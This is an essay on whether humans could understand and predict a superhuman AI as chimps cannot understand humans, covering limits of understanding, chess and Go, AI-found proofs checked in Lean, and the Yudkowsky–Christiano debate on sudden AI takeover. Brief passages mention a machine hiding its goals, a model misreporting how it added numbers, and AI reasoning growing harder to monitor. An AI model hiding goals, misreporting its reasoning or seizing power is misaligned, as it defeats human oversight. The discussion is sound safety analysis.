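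Humans can roughly estimate the physical limits on a smarter mind, while no chimp can work out anything comparable about a human brain. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. A room-temperature computer using all of the Sun's output could therefore erase at most about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second. A message from it to the nearest other star would take more than four years.

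But the numbers would be the same whether the computer was proving theorems or playing noughts and crosses. Similarly, knowing that a human brain runs on about 20 watts doesn't help anyone understand a general election. Hanson claims only that we can know a mind's general nature, which seems safe. Naam's use of game theory goes a little further, because parts that compete for energy must in some sense want it. But it also assumes that the parts have separate interests, which may be false of a machine designed as a single unit.

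### Are humans universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computation, makes a much stronger claim, known as universality. He holds that human minds, given time and tools, can understand anything that any mind can understand. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he responds to the worry that machines might one day think so well that we would be like insects to them. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything a machine can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove.

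The argument relies on a 1936 discovery by Alan Turing. He described an imaginary machine that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table of rules. He proved that a single machine of this type can imitate any other if the other machine's rules are first written on its tape. As far as anyone knows, this universal machine can carry out every computation that any computer can, however advanced. So can a patient person with a pencil and enough paper, because each step only involves looking up a rule. Nobody has found a chimp that can follow an arbitrary table of rules, so this is a real difference between the two species.

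Deutsch used the idea against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimp's. The forum discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes Deutsch's reply in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no computer could supply, then part of the world has no explanation, and Deutsch thinks we might as well return to believing in myths such as Persephone's.

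Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* reports that Rees was not persuaded and challenged Deutsch's optimism at a meeting on consciousness. The second half of Deutsch's reply is weak, because an explanation could be too long for any human to take in, or use concepts no human can form, without being supernatural. Other minds might use that explanation every day.

Speed and memory are also harder to dismiss than Deutsch suggests. Suppose a machine reaches an answer in 10¹⁵ simple operations, which a fast computer could do in seconds. A person doing one operation a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 million years. Deutsch would reply that people can use faster computers or add hardware to their own brains. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that even if a type of thought required a special brain part, an artificial device could send the same signals to the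 rest of the brain. That may be true of a future person with such a device, but it doesn't help anybody with an ordinary brain understand a machine today.

A bigger problem comes from Deutsch's guess, in the same interview, that somebody could install a complete human mind in an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. If so, the ape's brain has the right hardware too, yet no ape understands quantum theory. Understanding therefore requires the right program as well as hardware that can run any program. Deutsch thinks humans have the program of a "universal explainer". But he accepts that we have little explanation of how such a program works, and Turing's proof doesn't show that ours can explain everything.

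A weaker version of universality is about what human civilisation could achieve before the stars burn out. Chimps with their current minds would not build a rocket in that time. It is hard to name a useful task that a smarter machine could do but human civilisation would never manage. This is a reasonable argument that our abilities are nearer to such a machine's than to a chimp's. But an explanation that takes us ten million years to find would be useless for understanding a machine acting now.

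### Simulating a mind without understanding it

Suppose an AI designs a drug, and a person then repeats its entire computation by hand. She would arrive at the same design but might learn nothing about why the drug works. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

One commenter in the forum discussion about Deutsch says that as a kindergarten child, he could have learned every operation needed for a calculation in semiconductor physics, but would have had no idea what the operations were for. If he forgot one, he couldn't have worked it out again, and he might not have noticed that anything was missing. Someone who understands a calculation can usually shorten it, fix it and use the idea elsewhere.

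*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) connects understanding with compression. A table of a pendulum's positions over an hour is very long, but an equation and a starting position can replace it and also predict the next hour. The explanation also has to be one that people can use, since turning the table into a zip file makes it shorter but no clearer.

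AI researchers can read every number inside a neural network and still not know how it performs a task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore only conjecture that people can understand the algorithms such networks learn, and they call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism". Deutsch needs something like this conjecture to be true of every possible mind, but the universality of computation doesn't prove it for any mind.

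However, following rules without understanding them is often enough for checking a result. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

Finding these factors reportedly took Cole three years of Sundays. Anyone who can multiply can check them in a few minutes without knowing how he found them. A sufficiently detailed proof can be checked in the same way, because each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) contrasts such precise proofs with explanations in fluent English, which can be persuasive without being valid.

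Many results have no such check. A chess move wins by force only if it works against every defence. With 30 possible replies at each turn, a plan ten moves deep would have to cover up to 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences of replies. If a machine recommends an economic policy because it will make a country richer in fifty years, nobody can confirm that until then.

### Truths that may be closed to us

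Some philosophers defend cognitive closure, the view that a given kind of mind can never grasp certain truths. The linguist Noam Chomsky separates problems, which humans may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. In one of his examples, a rat can learn to run many mazes but not one that requires it to turn at every prime number, because it can't form the concept of a prime. Chomsky argues that human minds have limits too, because the biological structure that makes us good at some kinds of thinking must make us bad at others, just as a body built for running is no good for flying.

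The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks some questions have ordinary scientific answers that humans are unable to reach. His examples include free will, the self and the relation between mind and body, according to *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017). On mind and body, he argues that we know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and that neither would ever show us what connects them.

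The rat example shows that some minds cannot grasp some truths. It is weaker evidence about humans, who can define a new concept in words and teach it to someone who has never needed it. McGinn's list is also weak evidence. People failed for thousands of years to explain why children resemble their parents, so a philosopher in 1800 could have called heredity a permanent mystery, but biologists later explained it.

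Vlerick and Boudry reply to McGinn by separating the ability to represent an answer from the ability to find it intelligible. For example, physicists can write down quantum theory and use it to design lasers, although many of them say it never feels natural. We might likewise be able to state and test a theory of consciousness and still feel puzzled.

The physicist David Wolpert thinks evolution gives us a reason to expect severe limits on human understanding. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he points out that brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors no more intelligence than they needed. An ability needed for a complete science but useless on the savanna could then have evolved only as a by-product of something else. Yet humans developed quantum theory, which would also have been useless on the savanna.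 Wolpert recognises this puzzle and suggests that our talent for science may itself be a by-product. If so, we can't infer its limits from what our ancestors needed.

He also offers a statistical argument, which he calls crude. Every other species that has ever lived was unable to understand the whole of physical reality, so we probably are too. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for such cases, says that if all of *n* cases have had some property, the chance that the next one has it is

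(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

With a billion species, the formula puts the chance that we share their limitation at 99.9999999%. But none of those species could do algebra either, so the same formula makes it equally near-certain that humans can't do algebra. It is therefore unreliable for the one species we already know to be unusual.

Wolpert also mentions our small working memory, which is a less speculative limit. Our lifespan is another such limit. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 3.5 billion words in 80 years. No individual could finish reading an explanation ten times as long, even if each sentence were easy.

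### Help from tools and other people

Vlerick (2014) answers in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* that such limits apply to an unassisted brain. The Conversation's *Human intelligence* explains that humans can't sense ultraviolet light, X-rays or gravitational waves, but have built instruments that detect all three. In *The end of science?* (2020), Boudry, Vlerick and Edis extend this to thinking in general, arguing that people can find new ways to combine the tools that extend their minds, with no obvious end. *The end of science?* therefore puts the burden of proof on people like McGinn to show that no possible combination of tools would bring us closer to solving their mysteries.

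Boudry and colleagues have a good answer to anyone who claims to know that a question is closed to us. Nobody can list every possible tool for answering it, so nobody could show that it's closed. But that doesn't prove the question is open, and we could get closer to an answer without ever reaching it.

One theorem in mathematics lists all the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its original proof filled more than 10,000 pages, in hundreds of papers by about a hundred mathematicians. Few of them, if any, knew the whole proof in detail, but each could follow a part and trust colleagues with the rest. Humans might be able to follow a much smarter machine's reasoning in the same way, if it can be divided into parts that one person can understand.

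The reply becomes less convincing as the tool does more of the thinking. If a person relies on a second, equally advanced machine to tell her that the first is fine, she doesn't understand the first machine herself. Deutsch likes to quote Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. A commenter in the forum discussion objects that Einstein could afterwards take the important points from the page and reason further with them in his head. Whether the user can do this seems a sensible test for a tool.

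### Bigger brains and processes with no shortcut

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), the physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram tries to imagine what a mind with far more neurons than ours could do. He starts from what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that the only general way to find out what some processes will do is to run them step by step. Other processes have shortcuts. For example, if a sum of money doubles every year, a formula gives its size after 50 years without working out its size in each of the years in between.

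Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, starts with a row of black and white cells. The colour of each cell in the next row depends only on the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. A child could apply the rule, but the pattern it produces looks almost random. For decades, nobody could find the colour of the middle cell in a distant row without working through the rows before it.

If a process has no shortcut, a smarter machine can't find one either; it can only run the process faster. Irreducible processes therefore limit every mind, so they don't show that smarter machines will be incomprehensible. They are a reason to expect that the world will often surprise even a very advanced AI.

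No mind could have a perfect method for predicting others, either. Suppose a program could always predict whether any other program would answer yes or no. Somebody could then write a second program that uses the predictor to predict its own answer and gives the opposite one, making the prediction wrong. Deutsch, despite his optimism, agrees that without running a truly general AI, nobody could prove what it would never think.

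A gap between minds is more likely to appear in what Wolfram calls pockets of reducibility. These are regularities, such as the seasons within the weather, inside processes that mostly can't be predicted without working through every step. Wolfram thinks brains survive by finding such regularities and forming concepts from them. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, while today's neural networks can have millions of "emergent concepts", most of them unnamed. A bigger brain could keep more concepts in mind and notice connections between distant fields. A human listening to it might understand as little as a dog that hears a philosophy discussion and recognizes only an occasional "sit" or "fetch".

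Wolfram expects that a bigger brain could give us at least a rough explanation, like the ones adults give five-year-olds. He has also spent decades designing a programming language whose more abstract ideas once seemed obscure even to experts. People now learn many of these ideas through ordinary education, usually one level of abstraction at a time. This supports Deutsch, since better teaching was enough to make the ideas understandable.

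Whether a person can understand a pattern depends on its structure as well as its size. Suppose a machine bases a decision on 40 yes-or-no facts. If the facts work in groups of four, a person can study each group and then how the groups combine. But if every fact changes the importance of all the others, the simplest description may be a table of 2⁴⁰ cases, or about a trillion. A person could look up any row without seeing the reason for the whole. A machine with enough memory could use the table easily, though it is debatable whether the machine would understand it either.

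### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

We may be able to foresee what a smarter mind will achieve even when we can't follow its reasoning. By the Elo formula, a chess player rated 2800 should score about 99% against one rated 2000, so a spectator who knows only the ratings can be confident about the result. But even if the spectator could guess each of the stronger player's moves half the time, the chance of guessing 40 in a row would be 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

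A spectator needs only the players' past results to predict who will win, and doesn't need to know which of a huge number of possible games will lead to that win. But the spectator would have to be as good as the stronger player to predict every move, since anyone who always knew that player's next move could play it.

An escaped chimp can't foresee the tranquilliser dart, but after several escapes it might learn that the keepers always bring it back. That knowledge doesn't help it stay free. Similarly, a person who correctly predicts that a machine will win may be no better able to prevent it.

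To predict the result, we also need to know what the player wants. Deutsch points out that a general AI could decide in the middle of a chess game to make the most interesting move instead of a winning one, or to invent another game. We could then predict very little from its rating. So when we can't follow a machine's reasoning, its goals are the most useful thing to know about it.

### Which kinds of understanding survive?

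We should be able to know what general kind of system a smarter machine is, whatever else about it we fail to understand. Hanson's and Naam's arguments directly support this, and the arguments for closure hardly weaken it. Even if Wolpert is right that no human science will ever be complete, we can still know from an incomplete physics that a machine needs energy and can't send messages faster than light.

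Even if McGinn or Wolfram is right, we can still check some of a smarter mind's results, such as a multiplication or a detailed proof, however strange that mind is. Other results have no quick check, whether McGinn, Wolfram or Deutsch is right.

Goals are harder to judge because the arguments on both sides are mainly about our capacity to understand, which may not be the main obstacle. A machine could hide a goal that a child would understand. We may also be able to describe some goals only roughly. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) raises the possibility that AI models develop stable concepts that influence what they do but don't match human categories. Trying to understand a goal built from such concepts would be a little like a chimp trying to understand saving for a house.

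We cannot predict the particular actions of a player who is much better than we are. No amount of intelligence would fully solve this problem, because some processes, which Wolfram calls irreducible, can be predicted only by working through every step, and a program can be written to do the opposite of whatever is predicted. But people already have trouble predicting one another, so this limit would not by itself put us in the position of chimps.

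The chimp analogy is most likely to hold for our ability to follow a machine's reasoning. Deutsch shows at most that we could carry out every step. McGinn and Chomsky give a possible reason why we might not grasp what the steps mean, and Wolfram adds that some useful abstractions may be too large for us. Boudry and Vlerick's reply works as long as people can divide the reasoning among themselves and recombine it. Even where they can't, a machine with the goal of being understood could teach us some of its ideas, building each on the last, whereas no human can teach a chimp part of quantum theory this way.

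## Can people follow what today's superhuman systems do?

AI already plays chess and Go better than any human, and in 2026 it solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. We can therefore look at what happens when people try to understand a system that outperforms them. How well they succeed depends largely on whether they want to check that the system is right or to know why it is right.

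### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it may have found ideas that people have missed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for such ideas and tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers picked positions in which AlphaZero rated one plan clearly above another, and looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that was consistently higher along the better plan. Each such sum was a possible concept, though it had no name. They kept a concept only if it passed two tests. First, a weaker version of AlphaZero had to choose better moves after training on positions that illustrated the concept. Second, the concept had to fit patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than patterns in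 games between strong humans, which suggested that it was new.

Four chess grandmasters each tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then saw AlphaZero's choices, then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four improved. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from the moves.

Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice. The first test also removed any concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples. So people can apparently learn some of AlphaZero's new ideas, but the study didn't measure what share they can learn.

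Some of what a chess network does may not match any human concept. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level. In its early layers, the researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65%. They conclude that the deeper layers drift toward "alien representations". But those layers also have to choose a move, so the network may just be dropping information it no longer needs.

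### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from superhuman programs. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. By this measure, professional play began to improve markedly after 2016, the year AlphaGo beat the former champion Lee Sedol.

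Players also became more inventive. According to *AI makes humans better*, a news story about the study, the share of games containing innovative strategies rose from 62% in 2016 to 88% in 2018. Players had copied some of these strategies from the programs, but they also found strong moves that nobody had seen before, which suggests they hadn't only memorised the machines' moves.

A program judged the moves, so players who imitated programs may have scored somewhat better than they deserved. The study can't rule out other causes, although the timing makes AI the most likely one. The professionals did not catch up with the best programs, which could still give them a handicap of about two stones.

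A system can be superhuman overall and still make mistakes that people can understand and exploit. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program, using a tactic that a different program had discovered. He slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones while playing elsewhere on the board, and the program did not respond until it was too late. The tactic is easy to explain, and most good human players would have seen the danger.

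### A counterexample that anyone can check

In mathematics, checking a result can be separated more clearly from explaining it. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is a good example. It concerns rules that turn a few numbers, possibly complex ones, into equally many new numbers using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Such a rule is locally reversible if nearby inputs always give different outputs. The conjecture was that any rule that is locally reversible everywhere is also reversible as a whole, so that no two inputs, however far apart, give the same output.

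In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample that he had found with the help of Anthropic's Claude Fable. It turns three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into these three:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Anyone who knows school algebra can confirm that (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the rule is not reversible as a whole. A student can confirm that it is locally reversible by checking that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is never zero. It equals −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed the result with a computer proof checker on the day of the announcement.

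By 21 July, one day after the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was announced, mathematicians had found a geometric explanation for it, and Terence Tao had written about it on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Fortune (2026), by contrast, reported that AI was "reaching places where the human mind can't follow". Tao agreed that the formula looks like a miracle at first. More than a thousand coefficients in the determinant have to cancel, far more than the formula has coefficients to adjust. A random search would almost certainly never have found it.

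The explanation starts with multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one. Suppose you know only that the product is (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3). You can't tell whether the linear expression was *x* − 1, *x* − 2 or *x* − 3, so the multiplication isn't reversible. But if you also know that the linear expression was close to *x* − 1, only one answer fits, and this stays true if the product changes slightly. Multiplication is therefore locally reversible, as long as the two expressions have no root in common and a further condition fixes their sizes.

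These pairs of expressions form a space with too many dimensions, so the next step is to cut it down to three. The right cut leaves a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and multiplication becomes the rule that Alpöge announced. Tao could confirm this last step by calculation, but wrote that he had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Checking the counterexample takes minutes, but explaining most of it took a day. Tao's explanation includes a step that he had checked but did not fully understand. His explanation also shows how a person could have found the example, which may not be how Claude found it.

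### Proofs that come with code

Most results take more than a page of algebra to check. Nine mathematicians checked the disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May, but in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts at once, and few were likely to get that many expert readers. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard reported on his blog, the Xena Project, that about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer can check. Most mathematicians who write such code use Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof.

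A successful check doesn't settle everything. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that Buzzard thinks people should ask about any such code:

1. Does the formal statement match the one that mathematicians care about?
2. Does the code run without errors?
3. Does it prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

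None of these questions is about why the theorem is true. Code can also fail to support the explanation that comes with it. In September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in both a written and a Lean version. Torres reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two and found that they did not match. Anyone reading the written proof would therefore have been studying an argument that the computer had not checked.

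### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how accurately a simple formula estimates the number of primes up to any number *x*. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, for example, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error never grows much faster than √*x*.

One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which allows an error of roughly *x*ᵃ for some fixed power *a* between 1/2 and 1. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts had worked through the proof within two weeks. It connected old concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn, who helped develop some of its techniques, called it "a surprising synthesis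 of well-known ideas".

The proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis is much harder for people to understand. Alpöge found it with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. By the next day, dozens of people had run the code, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They also confirmed that it proves exactly the statement that experts had already put into Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Several independently written programs checked the proof, and two of them come with their own proof that they can't accept a false proof.

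Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they can't yet explain why. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Alpöge published no paper with the code. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length of a written version as 60,000 pages. A mathematician who read ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to finish it.

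Some of this difficulty comes from how Alpöge released the proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results from the same day by how well people have digested them. All three relied heavily on AI. The first, about frictionless fluid flow, has a proof that people can read. The second, about fluids with friction, has a broadly clear strategy but still needs a properly written proof. The Riemann proof is the least digested. Some AI proofs are therefore easier to follow than others, partly because of how much work people put into writing them up.

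People have already made some progress in understanding the Riemann proof. On 22 November, two days after its release, Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide explains how the hypothesis follows from thirteen other statements, but relies on the Lean code for the proofs of those statements. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) also lists a shortened version of the Lean proof from 25 November. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk on the proof in Cambridge by the number theorist Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the proof's ideas will take years.

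There is some reason to think they will succeed. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as anyone can yet tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. If so, specialists already know most of the concepts in it. They still have to find out whether the argument divides, like the enormous proof that classifies the finite simple groups, into parts that different people can master. If it depends on thousands of small steps with no larger pattern, it may have no short explanation.

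### Is a proof without insight worth anything?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. By that definition, 17 million lines of code don't count as a proof, even if a computer verifies them.

Mathematicians do want more than certainty, but certainty is also useful. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …". All became theorems the day the code passed its checks, although nobody could explain the proof.

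A proof that people can read may still be wrong. On the day Alpöge released a proof that mathematicians could trust but couldn't read, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a readable 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written it without AI, and one expert had already been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it, which they had found with the help of AI models.

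Long before modern AI, mathematicians accepted proofs that nobody could read in full. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map by having a computer work through almost two thousand cases. But people had chosen the method and understood why checking those cases proved the theorem. Most mathematicians, however, are still trying to work out the method used in the Riemann proof.

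### Can explanations keep up?

Experts took about two weeks to work through the quasi-Riemann proof. A single group spending two weeks on each of the 377 results that Quanta Magazine counts in OpenAI's October release would need more than 14 years. Many groups can work in parallel, and most of the results are surely easier. But OpenAI's model could produce a few hundred more long before people had understood the first ones. Tao has warned, The Decoder reports, that a shortage of proofs could turn into an overload.

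People could also lose the motivation to look for explanations. Mathematicians often value a hard problem more for the methods they develop while trying to solve it than for its answer. Tao (2026) pointed out that solving the Navier–Stokes problem, for example, would hardly change weather forecasting, and he feared that a solution produced mainly by AI could make the problem less likely to lead to further advances. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, he suggested that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for explaining it well.

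AI can also help with the explaining, as it did with Rubinstein's guide. How fast people can read and learn may then limit what they understand, even if no single idea is too hard for them.

### Reading the network itself

To understand a system, people need to know what happens inside it as well as follow the proofs it produces. Interpretability researchers try to work this out, but they have fully succeeded only with very small networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one network did addition on a kind of clock with 113 hours, where the count starts again after the last hour. The network represented numbers as angles on a circle and combined them using formulas from trigonometry. Nobody had taught it this method, but anyone who has studied trigonometry can follow it.

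Researchers can explain only fragments of what large language models do. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one instead. The team said its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a good explanation of one sum gives researchers little idea of how a model would plan a long project.

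The Anthropic example is also a reason not to rely on a model's own account of what it did. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that evaluators are finding models' written reasoning harder to rely on too.

In 2025, John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed a different approach, which is to invent words that people and machines can use for each other's concepts. They argue that we can't understand AI with our existing vocabulary because machines' concepts differ from ours. To test the idea, they added an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word. One such word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

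In both tests, people chose the concept and the model learned it. Teaching people a machine's concept is harder, because we can't teach a person by adjusting a few numbers, as we can with a model. Schut, Kim and colleagues came closest when they taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters. They could show the players moves on a chessboard, but a concept that a language model uses in planning or persuasion may have no equally clear examples.

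### The comparison with chimps

No chimp has checked, learned or taught a piece of human science. In an experiment by van Leeuwen and colleagues, chimps learned to get peanuts from a machine that people had built, and other chimps then learned from them, but none needed to know how the machine worked. No chimp could have asked for such a machine either, whereas people had been asking whether the Riemann hypothesis was true for more than 160 years before Claude helped to answer the question.

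Experts can understand how Lean checks a proof without understanding the AI that found it, because Lean's kernel is far simpler than the AI. People also designed Lean, wrote the statement that it checks, and can inspect any line of the proof. Somebody who accepts the chimp analogy could still object that Lean does the checking, not people. If a chimp had a lamp that lit up whenever a human theorem was true, the chimp wouldn't have checked the theorem. This is a fair point about someone who only hears that the code has passed.

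A better reply is that today's systems are too similar to us to be a fair test. They learned mathematics from human writing, and so far their proofs seem to use mostly human concepts. AlphaZero learned without studying human games, but people invented chess, and its rules are simple. A machine that had spent the equivalent of a thousand years developing its own science might use concepts we would first have to learn, each depending on many others. We can't infer from the examples in chess, Go and mathematics how far people would get in learning them.

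## Does the human rise over other apes predict a sudden rise in AI power?

The remaining claim in the chimp analogy is that AI will gain power over humans suddenly, as humans did over other apes. Yudkowsky argued for a sudden takeoff in debates with Robin Hanson in 2008 and Paul Christiano in 2021, and both sides discussed chimps at length in the later debate.

### From minor ape to ruler of the planet

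For hundreds of millions of years, evolution produced increasingly clever animals, but they gained only somewhat better instincts or memory. Then, within a few million years, one lineage of apes went from sticks and stones to spaceships and nuclear bombs. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, explains why Yudkowsky finds this striking. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimp and from chimp to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four (three is probably closer for the second). The first step made little difference to the world, but the second produced a species that took it over. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. If developers keep making networks a hundred times larger, most increases may bring modest improvements, but one may produce a machine that takes over.

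Alexander also works out how fast this would be on AI's timescale. Animals with brains have been evolving for roughly 500 million years, and AI research is about 70 years old. The seven million years since our ancestors split from those of chimps would then correspond to 70 × 7/500, or about one year. Alexander rightly calls the comparison forced, since nothing makes AI research progress in proportion to brain evolution.

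Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden rise in AI power doesn't require sudden jumps in the underlying progress. Suppose an AI's IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper about a better test score, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 changes society completely, although the rate of growth is the same. Yudkowsky also thinks that a missing idea can matter more than size. For example, the Wright brothers didn't succeed by copying a failed aeroplane and making its wings four times as long.

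### Christiano's reply

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff, but by "gradual" he means something much faster than most people would guess. World output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. He predicts that it will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, so growth would reach about 19% a year before it reached 100%. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

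The difference matters because it affects how much warning people would get. In Christiano's scenario, governments and companies would see AI changing the world for years before it became extremely powerful, and they could test weaker systems first. In Yudkowsky's, they might have almost no warning, and whoever built the first extremely powerful system would have to get it right without practice.

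Christiano answered the argument from chimps in a 2018 post, *Takeoff Speeds*. His reply has four steps:

1. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal reproduce in its present surroundings. For chimps, this has had little to do with designing technology or accumulating culture.
2. Simple changes that would have made chimps much better at these things could therefore have remained unmade.
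3. Once such abilities began to help our ancestors reproduce, natural selection could improve them quickly, because the easy improvements were still available.
4. AI developers want useful systems all the time. They should make the easy improvements as they go, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cared about profit from the start would never have had that jump.

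Christiano adds that human intelligence helps groups much more than it helps any one person. Someone who passes on a useful skill gains little from it personally, and natural selection acts mainly on individuals. So evolution was never selecting for the ability to dominate the planet, even though it eventually produced a species that does.

Yudkowsky replies that the important human ability is generality. Natural selection favoured people who could chip hand axes and outwit their neighbours, and the same brains could also build a nuclear power station, although nobody's ancestors had been selected for skill at nuclear physics. He accepts that progress may follow a different curve when developers aim for generality, but sees no reason why that curve should be smooth.

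The history of culture partly supports each of them. People built power stations without evolving new brains, so our ancestors' brains must have been far more general than their way of life required. But people needed thousands of years of accumulated knowledge to use that generality. A small change in the brain made the later rise possible, but the rise was not quick by human standards.

### Ngo's two doubts

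Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020), where he called it the "changing selection pressures argument". He thinks it depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would make chimps or other animals much better at accumulating culture. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI. Ngo gave the first a 50% chance and the second 30%.

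If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is only 0.5 × 0.3 = 15%. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because he was criticising a reply to one example, and that example was only part of the case for rapid self-improvement. He also thought that each further reply was more likely to miss the considerations that matter.

To judge the first claim, Ngo compared three explanations of why animals lack advanced culture. His percentages are rough guesses about which explanation is the most important:

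| Why animals lack advanced culture | Ngo's estimate | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful without nearly human mental and social skills | 40% | A rapid gain once AI has those skills |
| Natural selection did not favour it directly | 45% | Smoother progress, as Christiano expects |
| It is too complex for animals without those skills to acquire | 15% | A rapid gain once AI has those skills |

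Ngo supports the first explanation with Lewis and Laland's work on copying, in which a small gain in accuracy makes skills last much longer. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. People might suddenly become able to teach fishing, and much later become able to teach house-building, so the total number of skills could still rise smoothly. Ngo agreed this was a good point.

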